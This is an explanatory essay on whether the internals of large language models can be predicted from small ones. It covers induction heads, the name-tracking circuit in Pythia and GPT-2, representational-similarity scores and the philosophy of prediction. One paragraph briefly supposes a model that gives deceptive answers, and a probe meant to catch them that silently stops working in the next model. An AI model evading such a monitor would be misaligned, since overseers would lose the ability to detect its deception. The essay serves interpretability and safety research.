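# Predicting the internals of large AI models from small ones as a test of continuity

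## What the test is and which claim it tests

Predicting the internals of a large AI model from small ones is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers in this field do much of their most detailed work on small networks, because a person can analyze them piece by piece. The method is one way to test whether the findings also hold in large networks. Researchers use only the small models to predict what the large one should contain, then examine the large one to check.

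Suppose a researcher is studying a language model with 100 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). She finds that some of its attention heads, components that carry information from one place in a text to another, continue repeated patterns. If "Mrs Okafor" appeared earlier and "Mrs" has just appeared again, these heads attend to the earlier "Okafor" and make the model more likely to predict it next. They are called induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them by a test on a sequence of random tokens (words or pieces of words) that repeats in the same order. On the second pass, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's score.

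The researcher now picks a model 50 times larger, with five billion parameters, whose internals nobody has studied. Before examining it, she writes down three predictions: it will have induction heads, they will be in its early to middle layers, and disabling them will reduce its ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt more than disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads would.

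She is fictional, but her predictions can be checked. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) measured all of this in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Her first two predictions hold, since induction scores were similar across sizes and most of the induction heads were in the early to middle layers. Whether the third holds depends on which heads she disables. Disabling the heads with the highest induction scores lowers accuracy more than disabling random heads, as she predicted. But some of those heads also carry a compact encoding of the task, called a "function vector". If she spares the strongest function-vector heads and disables only the remaining induction heads, accuracy in models above a billion parameters falls about as much as it does with random heads, and her prediction fails. In the 70-million-parameter model,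 the two kinds of head mattered about equally. Induction heads therefore persist as models get larger, but they mostly lose their importance for in-context learning.

### Terms

The models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, and the numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, from which each layer takes its input and to which it adds its output. A layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions, and usually an MLP, a block of neurons that works on one position at a time. Pythia is a set of models of different sizes trained on the same data with the same recipe, which makes it convenient for comparisons across scale. The Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt used range from 48 heads in the smallest to 1,024 in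 the largest.

A feature is a property of the input or context, such as the text being in French, that a model represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. A circuit is a small set of connected components that together carry out a task. An induction head is one half of a circuit. In the standard version, it depends on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token into the position after it.

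Most of the remaining terms describe things researchers do to a model. Ablation means disabling a component, or replacing its output with something uninformative such as its average, to see how much the behaviour depends on that component. Patching means inserting an activation from one run of the model into another to see whether the behaviour transfers too. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations to change what the model does. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations without changing the model. Its AUROC measures how well it separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cautions that probes detect correlations, so a high AUROC shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

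### Two kinds of continuity

Behavioural continuity is the claim that a model's outputs and scores change gradually with scale, whatever happens inside it. Developers routinely rely on something like it when they use small models to choose the data mixture and training settings for large ones, as *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes. This doesn't always work, because on some benchmarks models do no better than guessing until they are trained with a great deal of computation.

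Mechanistic continuity is the claim that a larger model computes its behaviour with the same kinds of internal parts as a smaller one, or with parts that have changed in a predictable way. It neither implies nor follows from continuity of behaviour. Yin and Steinhardt's models can learn from examples in the prompt at both small and large sizes, but the roles of their attention heads change with size. Internal parts can also develop gradually while behaviour changes abruptly, at least during training. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 (as on a clock with 113 hours). For a long time it did well only on sums from its training data, and then it rather suddenly got the others right too. The circuit for the general solution had been forming gradually from about the 1,400th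 pass through the data to the 9,400th, while performance on unseen sums stayed flat.

The mechanistic claim is the one that matters for learning about safety from successive models. People who develop AI in steps hope to apply what they learn from one model to the next, but what they learn often depends on the model's internals. For example, a developer might fit a probe that reliably flags deceptive answers. The next model may look much the same on every behavioural test but represent deception along a different direction, or do the relevant computation somewhere the probe doesn't reach. The probe would then stop working without any change in the test scores.

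In an appendix to a 2023 paper, Nanda and colleagues imagine that researchers come to understand small models thoroughly but large ones only in fragments. Researchers could then use the small models to decide what to measure in the large ones, hoping to track an ability before it shows up in behaviour. Nanda and colleagues thought this "relatively plausible" and cited the work on induction heads as a case where it had already happened. This is a weaker proposal than a prediction test, because researchers could know what to measure without being able to predict the result. They also acknowledged that, even for their own small network, they had no general way to predict when the jump would happen.

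### Three grades of evidence

Most of what people know about mechanisms across scale comes from retrospective comparison, in which researchers examine small and large models together and then describe what they share. Olsson and colleagues compared 34 models, with the full-scale ones ranging from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. Every ordinary model with more than one layer formed induction heads, and each became sharply better at using earlier context during the same stretch of training. They reasonably ask where a change between small and large models could have gone unseen. But they rate this argument only as "Analogy" and advise caution, because larger models have more heads, so other mechanisms might form at the same moment and together contribute more than induction heads. Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues later found a rival mechanism, the function vector, and Yin and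 Steinhardt found that the heads carrying it matter more than induction heads for learning from examples in the prompt. But Olsson and colleagues measured a different ability, and in Pythia the function-vector heads appear around training step 16,000, well after the induction heads appear around step 1,000.

In a held-out-scale test, the researcher fits a trend to the smaller models of an existing set and checks it on a larger one left out of the fit, so the prediction can fail. It would probably fail for function-vector scores in Pythia. These are very low at 70 million parameters and unusually high at 1 and 1.4 billion, but Yin and Steinhardt see no clear trend with size overall. A line through the five smallest models would likely have overshot on the next two. The weakness of such a test is that the larger models already exist, so the researcher may have read about them, or may have tried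 four quantities and reported only the one that extrapolated well.

A prospective prediction is a dated, public prediction about the internals of a larger model (the target), made from a smaller one (the source) before anyone has examined the target's internals. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares the representations of language models with those of vision models, has workable definitions for distinguishing such predictions from other analyses. A prediction is "frozen" if the researchers computed it from the features of single models before they had any cross-model score for the new models. An analysis is exploratory if it had no decision rule fixed in advance, and post hoc if the researchers formulated the claim after seeing the result. Under these definitions, an old model can be a target as long as nobody has yet computed the score in question.

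Researchers have registered predictions about induction heads, but these were predictions across training time, not from small models to large ones. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) followed small Pythia models through training to see whether an early component of the induction circuit gives warning of the ability to copy repeated text. It did, but the registered prediction was wrong in two ways. The warning came earlier than predicted, and plain training loss, the rival signal, did better than predicted. Without the registered prediction, readers would learn that the early component gives warning, but not that the forecast was wrong.

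### Does the order of events matter?

Philosophers of science have argued for nearly two centuries about whether evidence supports a theory more when the theory predicted it than when the theory was built to fit it, which they call accommodation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) sets out the positions. Karl Popper held that a confirmation should count only if the prediction was risky, meaning that without the theory we would have expected something else. Deborah Mayo calls a test severe to the extent that the hypothesis would probably fail it if the hypothesis were false. By that standard, predicting that the larger model will have induction heads is by now a weak test, because even someone who doubts mechanistic continuity would expect to find them. Predicting that disabling them will lower accuracy by 15 to 20 points is a much more severe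 test.

Accommodation is less likely to fail because the researcher can usually adjust something. Mayo gives the example of a study that compared many infant training practices with later personality traits. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. A researcher comparing two models can similarly choose how strong an attention head must be to count, which tasks to run and what to substitute for an ablated output. Under some combination of these choices, the two models will probably look alike.

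Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, locate the trouble in overfitting, where a theory follows the accidents of the data as well as the pattern. They imagine two scientists. Penny builds a theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data first. Translated to this setting, Penny has measured five Pythia models and predicts the two largest, and Annie has measured all seven and describes the trend. If both end up with the same curve, it is no better for being Penny's. If the curves differ but both are on the table, one can compare them directly with the Akaike score,

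log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters, so that flexibility costs something. Penny's success tells us something extra when we can't see how the two of them arrived at their curves. Then it is evidence that she didn't overfit.

Others deny that timing adds anything. John Maynard Keynes wrote that "the peculiar virtue of prediction or predesignation is altogether imaginary". He thought predictions impress us because the people who make them usually had independent grounds for their hypothesis. Colin Howson's counterexample is an urn of black and white tickets. If you draw many times and set your estimate of the proportion of black tickets to match the draws, the draws support the estimate very well even though you built it from them. John Worrall holds that evidence counts in full, regardless of when it became known, unless it was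 needed to fix a free parameter in the theory. He defends this view again in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*.

Induction heads are a clear example of this. If the circuit needs two heads in successive layers, an ordinary one-layer transformer can't have it, and the one-layer models do lack it. Nothing in the account could have been adjusted to fit that result, so it doesn't matter when the prediction was made.

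I think Worrall's side has the better of the argument in principle.

But hardly any claim about a large model's internals is that rigid, and a reader of the finished paper can seldom tell how many choices the researcher tried first. A dated prediction is an easy way for her to show that she made her choices before seeing the answer.

The prediction's stated date must be accurate. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, discuss a scientist who "predicts" data already in her drawer, and she would naturally seem to be claiming more support than she has. Predicting first also has a disadvantage. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that data are less likely to be manipulated or fabricated if the theory came afterwards. Someone who has made a public prediction has a motive to find it confirmed, which is a good reason to let other people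 run the check.

### The four parts of a test

Any such test needs a matching criterion, a rule fixed beforehand for deciding whether parts of the source and target models are the same mechanism. The fictional researcher's third prediction was right or wrong depending on whether heads with two functions counted. The result can also depend on whether matching parts must have the same wiring. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, has heads that continue repeated patterns by a different route, using copied information about position. These heads match the usual ones under a rule based on behaviour, but may not under a rule based on wiring.

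The test also needs a stated prediction that names the quantity and how it will be measured. "Disabling induction heads will impair in-context learning" is too vague, because researchers use "in-context learning" for two things. Olsson and colleagues compare the model's prediction error at the 500th token of a text with its error at the 50th, while Yin and Steinhardt count correct answers after ten worked examples. In models above 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads does more harm than disabling function-vector heads on the first measure, and less on the second. Small-model theory can sometimes provide a numerical prediction. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a simplified transformer and task, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length. Doubling the context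 length should therefore roughly quadruple that time, a prediction that could turn out false in a larger model.

Researchers must be able to check the prediction on the target model. Olsson and colleagues could not provide complete ablations for their full-scale models, so a prediction about ablation at 13 billion parameters would have gone partly untested.

The last part of the test is the score, which records how close the prediction came and whether it beat a baseline that requires no mechanistic insight. The obvious baseline is to predict the same value as in the largest source model. Induction scores barely change with model size, so this baseline would predict them very well, and matching it would be little evidence that a researcher understands the circuit.

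## When two models count as having the same mechanism

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott uses an invented example to ask what a finding about one model predicts about any other. A researcher studying Pythia-14M, a very small model, finds two attention heads that link adjectives to their nouns, so that "quick" and "brown" go with "fox". She reports them as heads 1 and 2 of layer 4. As worded, her finding predicts nothing about another model, because the heads in a layer have no natural order and training starts from random numbers. If someone trained the same model again from different random numbers, heads 3 and 4 might link adjectives to nouns instead.

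Layers are ordered, but the same layer number can fall at different relative depths in different models. Pythia-410M has 24 layers with 16 heads each, while the larger Pythia-1B has 16 layers with 8 heads each. Layer 12 is halfway up the first model and three-quarters of the way up the second, and layer 20 exists only in the first. A prediction about a target model therefore has to identify a mechanism by something other than its layer and head numbers.

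### Five ways for parts to correspond

Neuroscientists have a similar problem, because no two brains are identical. They match cells across animals by what the cells do, when they develop and what they connect to, among other things. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five such axes of correspondence for language models. Previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one and form the first half of the induction circuit, can illustrate all five.

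Two components correspond on the functional axis if they do the same job. For example, one might predict that the larger model has previous-token heads and that disabling them stops it from continuing repeated patterns. The developmental axis concerns timing, so one might predict that these heads appear after training on about two billion tokens. A positional prediction could place them in layer 3 (absolute position) or a third of the way up the stack (relative position). The relational axis concerns connections, so one might predict that induction heads in a later layer take input from the previous-token heads.

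The configurational axis is the least developed. Two components correspond on this axis if they occupy the same region of some geometric space, such as the space of possible weights. One might then predict that the weights of previous-token heads cluster in the same region in both models, but it's hard to say what that would mean when the models' weight matrices differ in size. Trott offers this axis mainly as an intuition and knows of no study that has applied it to induction heads.

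He requires two circuits to share a function before calling them the same, and treats the other axes as further evidence. Parts that are wired differently can still match on function alone, as with the GPT-2 heads that seem to continue repeated patterns in a different way.

### When and where previous-token heads form

Trott looked for previous-token heads in 36 models: Pythia at 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds of each size. He ran the models on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each and gave every head a score,

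R = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n,

where n is the number of tokens in a sentence and A(i, i − 1) is the share of the head's attention at token i that goes to the token before it. A head that always looks exactly one token back scores 1. Trott repeated the measurement at 16 points in training and followed the highest score in each model.

In all four model sizes, that score began rising sharply at around step 1,000, or roughly two billion tokens. He fitted one smooth curve to all 36 models, using training step as the only input, and it accounts for 95% of the variation. The location of the heads was much less consistent across models. Even among the nine 14M models, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 in some and layer 4 in others, and across sizes there was only a weak tendency to peak in the middle layers.

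So a researcher could predict when these heads form far better than where they form. But the curve was fitted to all four sizes at once, so this comparison is retrospective. The timing also varies so little that "the same step as in the largest source model" would be a hard baseline to beat. The differences between sizes are a better subject for prediction. Larger models started earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher peaks, and someone who had seen only the three smaller sizes could have guessed this about the fourth.

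Trott also acknowledges that he measured only where the heads attend. He didn't disable any of them, so the study doesn't test the functional axis, the one he considers indispensable.

### Different circuits, same mechanism

Another way to compare circuits is to list the connections between components in each and count how many appear in both. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) shows that this can be badly misleading, even within a single model.

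The study used a copying task in which the model sees a random sequence such as A B C D, then some distracting tokens, then A B C, and should continue with D. The rule was the same in all five conditions, but the tokens differed in how common they are in Pythia's training data, with four frequency bands and one mixed condition. An automated method called ACDC then searched for the circuit by removing connections one at a time and leaving out those whose removal barely changed the output. Three runs per condition in each of five models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits.

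The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, and more so in bigger models. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from different frequency bands shared about 37% of the connections that appeared in either. But two circuits from the same band, found with fresh samples of tokens, shared about 39%, so the low overlap between bands is weak evidence that the model has separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

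Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. They added the connections that ACDC had found for only one band to the core that all conditions shared. These connections helped on the other bands 81 to 97% as much as on their own. In models above 70 million parameters, when the team replaced the internal state at the last token with the state from a prompt in another band, the model gave that prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. The band-specific connections still helped about two or three percentage points more on their own band. This advantage was not significant under other ablation methods, but some of those methods also ruined the models' accuracy, so they are weak evidence that the advantage was an artifact.

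Perhaps any two circuits would count as the same under these tests. To check, the team trained small transformers on a task with two rules: copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. The first token of the prompt determines which rule applies. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and using the table depended on MLPs. The circuits the same procedure found for the two rules shared about 21% of their connections, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

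When a researcher predicts a larger model's internals from a smaller one, a mismatch between lists of connections shouldn't count as a failure by itself. If two searches of the same 1.4B model agree on 39% of connections, it isn't reasonable to require a prediction from a smaller model to do better. Lists from models of different sizes often can't even be compared item by item, since Pythia-410M has about 80,000 possible connections and Pythia-1B about 10,000. But if the researcher excuses every structural mismatch, her prediction can't be falsified. She needs to say beforehand which intervention result would show that the mechanism is different, as the failed transfer did in the two-rule models.

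This study is limited evidence because it covers one family of models and two tasks, the second being a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement. ACDC also keeps or drops a connection at all token positions together, which could make circuits seem more interchangeable than they are. A match between components can also mislead. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues (2026) in which the same attention head kept its general role across differently worded prompts but carried different internal signals.

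### Why similar representations are weak evidence

A researcher can compare two models' representations without matching their parts. She gives both models the same thousand inputs, records the activations, and checks whether inputs that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. The models can have different widths, because she compares relations between inputs rather than individual neurons. One common score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities. Another, mutual nearest neighbours, finds each input's closest neighbours (often ten) in each model and counts how many the models share.

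Such scores are the main evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge toward a shared statistical model of reality, even if they differ in architecture or one was trained on images and the other on text. If that were right, a small model's representations would be a rough version of a large one's, and Trott suggests that larger models might then converge on similar mechanisms too.

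The strongest reply is *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), which shows that the scores rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. With a fixed number of inputs, wider representations get a higher CKA by chance. Depth also raises the scores, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 6-layer models have 36 pairs and two 24-layer models have 576, so the deeper models are more likely to have a high score by chance.

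Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the inputs of one model, which removes any real correspondence, and repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. They count only the excess over the shuffled scores. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry, and describe this as refining the hypothesis rather than refuting it.

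You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, accept the correction but dispute the conclusion. They compared the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network, and found that models converge on this large-scale structure as well. Agreement weakened when they also required the distances to match. Some of the convergence is therefore real, but the amount depends on the score used, and an uncorrected score will probably overstate the continuity between a small source model and a wider, deeper target.

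Like a probe, even a properly corrected score is a weak matching criterion, because it doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives an example from human vision, where researchers can read an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object. Similarly, two language models could both represent which name appears twice in a sentence, while only one uses this to predict the next name.

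A high representational similarity score isn't decisive evidence that two models have the same mechanism. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) formally derives functional similarity from representational similarity for every task that depends only on the input. But "functional" there refers to the information one could extract from a representation, and the later layers of a model may leave much of that information unused. A low score isn't decisive either, because representations that serve a network equally well can have different patterns of similarity, as Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*.

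Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make similarity more informative by comparing sets of models. They make variants of each model by altering components that don't matter for the task. If two models run the same algorithm, a variant of the first should be about as similar to the second model as to the first. They tested this on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four algorithms that sort the list averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the two that count.

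Sun and Toneva also applied the method to a name-tracking task. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Pythia models of different sizes matched each other well, with an average of 0.73, as did two sizes of GPT-2, with an average of 0.92. Between the two families the average was 0.13. They conclude that, for this task, interpreting Pythia-160M would be enough to interpret Pythia-2.8B. But to make their variants they needed to know which components belonged to the circuit in each model, and they took this information from earlier studies. The method can therefore help to check a prediction about a large model only after someone has found the circuit in that model.

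### One claim at five levels of strictness

The name-tracking task also shows how much depends on the wording of a prediction. Suppose a researcher has found a circuit for it in Pythia-160M, in which early heads detect that "John" appears twice and later heads copy the other name to the end of the sentence. She wants to predict what Pythia-2.8B does. Here are five versions of her claim, with invented numbers:

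1. Some components of the larger model matter for choosing "Mary".
2. It has heads that attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and raise that name's score, and disabling them lowers accuracy more than disabling the same number of random heads.
3. Those heads also depend on earlier heads that detect the repeated name. If she patches in the earlier heads' output from a sentence where "Mary" is the repeated name, the later heads copy "John" instead.
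4. In addition, the copying heads are between 60 and 80% of the way up the stack, and disabling them removes 40 to 60% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John".
5. In addition, the copying heads have the same layer and head numbers as in the small model, and the two circuits share 90% of their connections.

The first claim is almost certain to be true, because any model that reliably gets the answer must use some of its components to do so. It would hold even for a model whose mechanism has nothing in common with the small model's.

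The architecture nearly guarantees half of Claim 2, although the claim sounds much more specific. Only attention heads can move the name to the end of the sentence, so something like a copying head has to exist. The half about ablation could fail, but possibly for the uninteresting reason that other heads in circuits for this task sometimes take over when a researcher disables the main ones.

Claim 3 could be wrong in a way that matters. The larger model might produce the right name without using the repetition, and her patch would then have no effect on the copying heads. Earlier studies did find different circuits for this task in two real models, GPT-2 and Pythia.

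Claim 4 would be impressive if it came true, because few rival accounts predict those numbers. But if the heads are 55% of the way up, she has misjudged their position and may still be right about how they work. Trott's results suggest that she shouldn't be strict about position, and her prediction should at least allow for how much it varies between training runs of same-size models.

Claim 5 fails for trivial reasons. Even Pythia-160M would probably fail it if someone retrained it from a different seed. The larger model has 1,024 heads, compared with 144 in the smaller one, and Tigges and colleagues found that the larger model's circuits for such tasks use more components even when the algorithm is the same. Requiring 90% overlap is also unreasonable, because repeated searches of a single model can fall far short of it.

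She can register claims 2, 3 and 4 separately and name claim 3 in advance as the test of mechanistic continuity. If claim 3 holds and claim 4 fails, the larger model uses the same mechanism, but she can't yet predict its position or strength. If claim 2 holds and claim 3 fails, the larger model also copies the name but selects it in a different way.

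## Predicting circuits in a larger model

Researchers have compared circuits in small and large models several times. Every case described here is retrospective, but one can still ask what a researcher who had seen only the smallest model would have predicted, and whether she would have been right. This makes her predictions look slightly better than they would have been, because it is easy to word a prediction well once you know the result.

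Induction heads are the easiest case, since predictions about circuits with more parts can go wrong in more ways. Someone who had seen only the smallest of Olsson and colleagues' full-scale models would have correctly predicted that the largest, a thousand times its size, also has induction heads and that they form at about the same point in training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found similarly consistent timing in most Pythia models.

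### The name-tracking circuit, step by step

Researchers know the circuit for the name-tracking task especially well. They call the task indirect object identification, because in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the missing word "Mary" is the indirect object. They measure performance by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Wang and colleagues worked out the circuit in 2022 in GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters. Tigges and colleagues followed their procedure in Pythia-160M and described this version:

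1. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads respond to the repetition too.
2. S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, here John) pass on which name occurred twice and where it stood.
3. Name-mover heads use this information to attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" rather than "John", and raise the score of the name they attend to.
4. Copy-suppression heads lower the scores of words that have already appeared and that the model is about to predict. Both names qualify, but "John" appeared more often, so its score drops more.

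In GPT-2 Small, copy-suppression heads lower the score of "Mary" and make the answer worse. Disabling these heads in Pythia makes its answers worse, the opposite of what a researcher would predict from GPT-2 Small. The two models are close in size, so scale is unlikely to explain the difference.

### From 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters

Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They estimated how much each connection between components mattered, then kept the smallest set of top-ranked connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. While testing a set, they replaced the activations on all other connections with those from a sentence with the opposite answer ("Mary gave a drink to"), so the performance had to come from the circuit alone. They left out the 6.9B and 12B models because they required too much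 compute. The 70M model never learns to track names, so the comparison of name-tracking circuits starts at 160M.

They then measured how much of each step comes from heads of the known types. For the last step, they divided the direct effect of the name-mover and copy-suppression heads on the logit difference by the direct effect of all heads. This share would fall if a larger model found the name through an unfamiliar mechanism, but it stayed above 70% from 160M to 2.8B parameters. The shares for the earlier steps were generally above 50%, which is less reassuring because almost half of the effect could come from heads that nobody has classified. The rule for the earliest step was also lenient, since a head counted if its induction or duplicate-token score was above average and its attention pattern looked right on inspection.

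Still, a researcher who had studied only Pythia-160M would have been right to predict that S-inhibition heads steer the name-mover heads in the 2.8B model. This success is fairly informative because it concerns how the model selects the name, not just whether some head copies it.

A prediction that listed exact parts would have done worse. When comparing model sizes, Tigges and colleagues write that the larger models' circuits have duplicate-token heads and the 160M circuit doesn't, although their own description of the 160M circuit, which the steps above follow, includes them. A list of individual heads can also go out of date as a single model trains. Head 6 in layer 4 of Pythia-160M became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model kept solving the task.

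The circuit comparison leaves out the 6.9B and 12B Pythia models, whose behaviour departs from the trend. Pythia models between 410M and 2.8B learned to track names fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned more slowly, at about the pace of the 160M model. Someone extrapolating from the smaller models would have missed this, and the study has no circuits that could explain it. This is one reason Pythia-12B would make a good target for a sealed prediction.

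Tigges and colleagues also think it very possible that trends would differ on more complex tasks, which small models can't solve and which allow a wider range of algorithms. Their other three tasks were simple too: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, completing "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject.

### Does a larger model have a larger circuit?

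On all four tasks, circuits in larger models tended to have more components. The correlation between model size and the average number of components was 0.9 for the year task, 0.72 for both name tracking and verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. Pythia has only six sizes in this range, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only the one for the year task does.

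A researcher could reasonably have predicted that the larger model's circuit would have more components, but a baseline could match that prediction. Pythia-2.8B has about seven times as many attention heads as Pythia-160M, so a random 2% of its heads would also contain more heads than a random 2% of the smaller model's. Tigges and colleagues suggest that more heads take on the same role in larger models. That claim is more interesting, and a researcher could test it separately by counting the heads of each type.

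Whether circuits grow or shrink with model size depends on whether we count their parts or measure their share of the model. In the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues used, the circuit kept 29 to 32% of all connections in Pythia-70M but only 2.5 to 3.2% in Pythia-1.4B. Part of that drop may be specific to the smallest model, which answered correctly only 30 to 67% of the time, while the others did so at least 93% of the time. Both studies can be right, since their tasks and search methods differ and a larger model may use more parts but a smaller share of its total. Anyone predicting circuit size therefore has to specify whether they mean a count or a share.

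### The right number of heads in the wrong place

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026), a single-author preprint, compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba. The two families have different kinds of attention. An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions, and copies values from the positions that match. In Pythia, every head has its own queries, keys and values. The Qwen models use grouped query attention, in which each head has its own queries but groups of six or seven heads share one set of keys and values to save memory.

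Venkatesh used three tasks: tracking names, continuing a pattern in a sequence of random tokens, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. For each model, Venkatesh disabled heads in order of importance until the model had lost 80% of its performance. The table gives the number of heads this took and the position of the most important head for name tracking. Layers are numbered from 0, and the relative depth is the layer number divided by the number of layers. The column for facts uses only facts that all models in the family could recall.

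| Model | Names | Random sequences | Facts | Top head for names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | layer 8 of 12 (0.67) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 | layer 12 of 24 (0.50) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 | layer 16 of 32 (0.50) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 (8 in the text) | layer 23 of 24 (last layer) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | layer 0 of 28 (first layer) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | layer 0 of 28 (first layer) |

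A researcher who had seen only Qwen2.5-0.5B would have correctly predicted that disabling one head is enough to ruin name tracking in the 7B model, where doing so reduced the logit difference by 90%. She would also have predicted that this head is in the last layer, but it was in the first. Starting from Pythia-160M, she would have placed the top head about two-thirds of the way up the larger models, but it was halfway up. Venkatesh describes Pythia's top head as moving deeper with scale, which is true of its layer number but not of its depth relative to the total number of layers.

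On random sequences, Pythia-160M did much worse than chance, and disabling 20 heads made no real difference, so Venkatesh concludes that it has no measurable induction circuit. If she had used this result to predict the larger model, she would have wrongly expected no such circuit in Pythia-1.4B, which does the task well. But Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia-160M does use induction heads when it tracks names. Venkatesh's test may be at fault, because only one token in each sequence appears twice.

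Venkatesh concludes that the type of attention predicts circuit concentration better than the number of parameters does. The data fit this conclusion, but Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training recipes, which could also explain the result. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the cause would require matched models trained with and without shared keys and values.

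Part of the contrast may also come from how heads are counted. Disabling one shared set of keys and values in Qwen disturbs every head that uses it, so one "head" can stand for six or seven. That is more than the two to five heads that had to be disabled before Pythia lost its ability to track names. If the Qwen counts for random sequences are also counts of shared sets, then two to six sets correspond to between 14 and 42 heads, a range that includes Pythia's 22 and 28. The gap for facts is too wide to explain this way, but it depends heavily on which facts are tested. When Venkatesh tested Pythia-6.9B on all the facts it knew, disabling four heads did as much damage as disabling 93 had before.

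A more basic problem with the first-layer result is that disabling part of that layer may simply break the model, since everything later in the model builds on its output. Venkatesh's controls don't rule this out, because they disabled heads in other layers. A better control would test whether the model can still predict ordinary text with the same head disabled. The name-tracking results are mixed on this point. With the head disabled, Qwen2.5-7B gave the names almost equal probability, as one would expect of a broken model, while Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the wrong name a much higher probability, which looks like a more specific effect.

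It's also suspicious that the same layer was critical for names and for facts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports a tradeoff, in models of up to 4 billion parameters, between how stable a circuit is across examples of one task and how distinct it is from the circuits for other tasks. The first layer of the larger Qwen models could be an extreme case of stability without distinctness. The critical head in that layer also can't be a name mover of the kind in Pythia, because there are no earlier heads to pass it information about which name occurred twice. The study is therefore evidence about concentration and position, but it shows very little about whether the larger Qwen models use the same algorithm as the smallest one.

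The discrepancy over facts in Qwen2.5-0.5B also matters because Venkatesh claims a "discrete phase transition" between 0.5B and 1.5B, partly on the grounds that the smaller model needs eight ablations and the larger one needs one. The preprint's table gives one for both. If the table is right, the number of heads doesn't change, and the remaining difference is the head's position, which moves from layer 4 to layer 0.

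### A task the small models can't do

In all these cases, the smaller models could do most of the tasks. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a task that smaller models couldn't do, which was answering multiple-choice questions by giving the letter of the correct option. Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, chose the right letter 68% of the time. The 1B and 7B models scored 25% and 26%, about what guessing would give. They also failed an easier version that required no knowledge, only picking which of four options matched a given word.

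The small models therefore had no circuit from which to predict the large model's. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the ability to answer multiple-choice questions appears only in large models because such questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is hard to learn. If so, a small model trained on more of these questions might have had a circuit to predict from.

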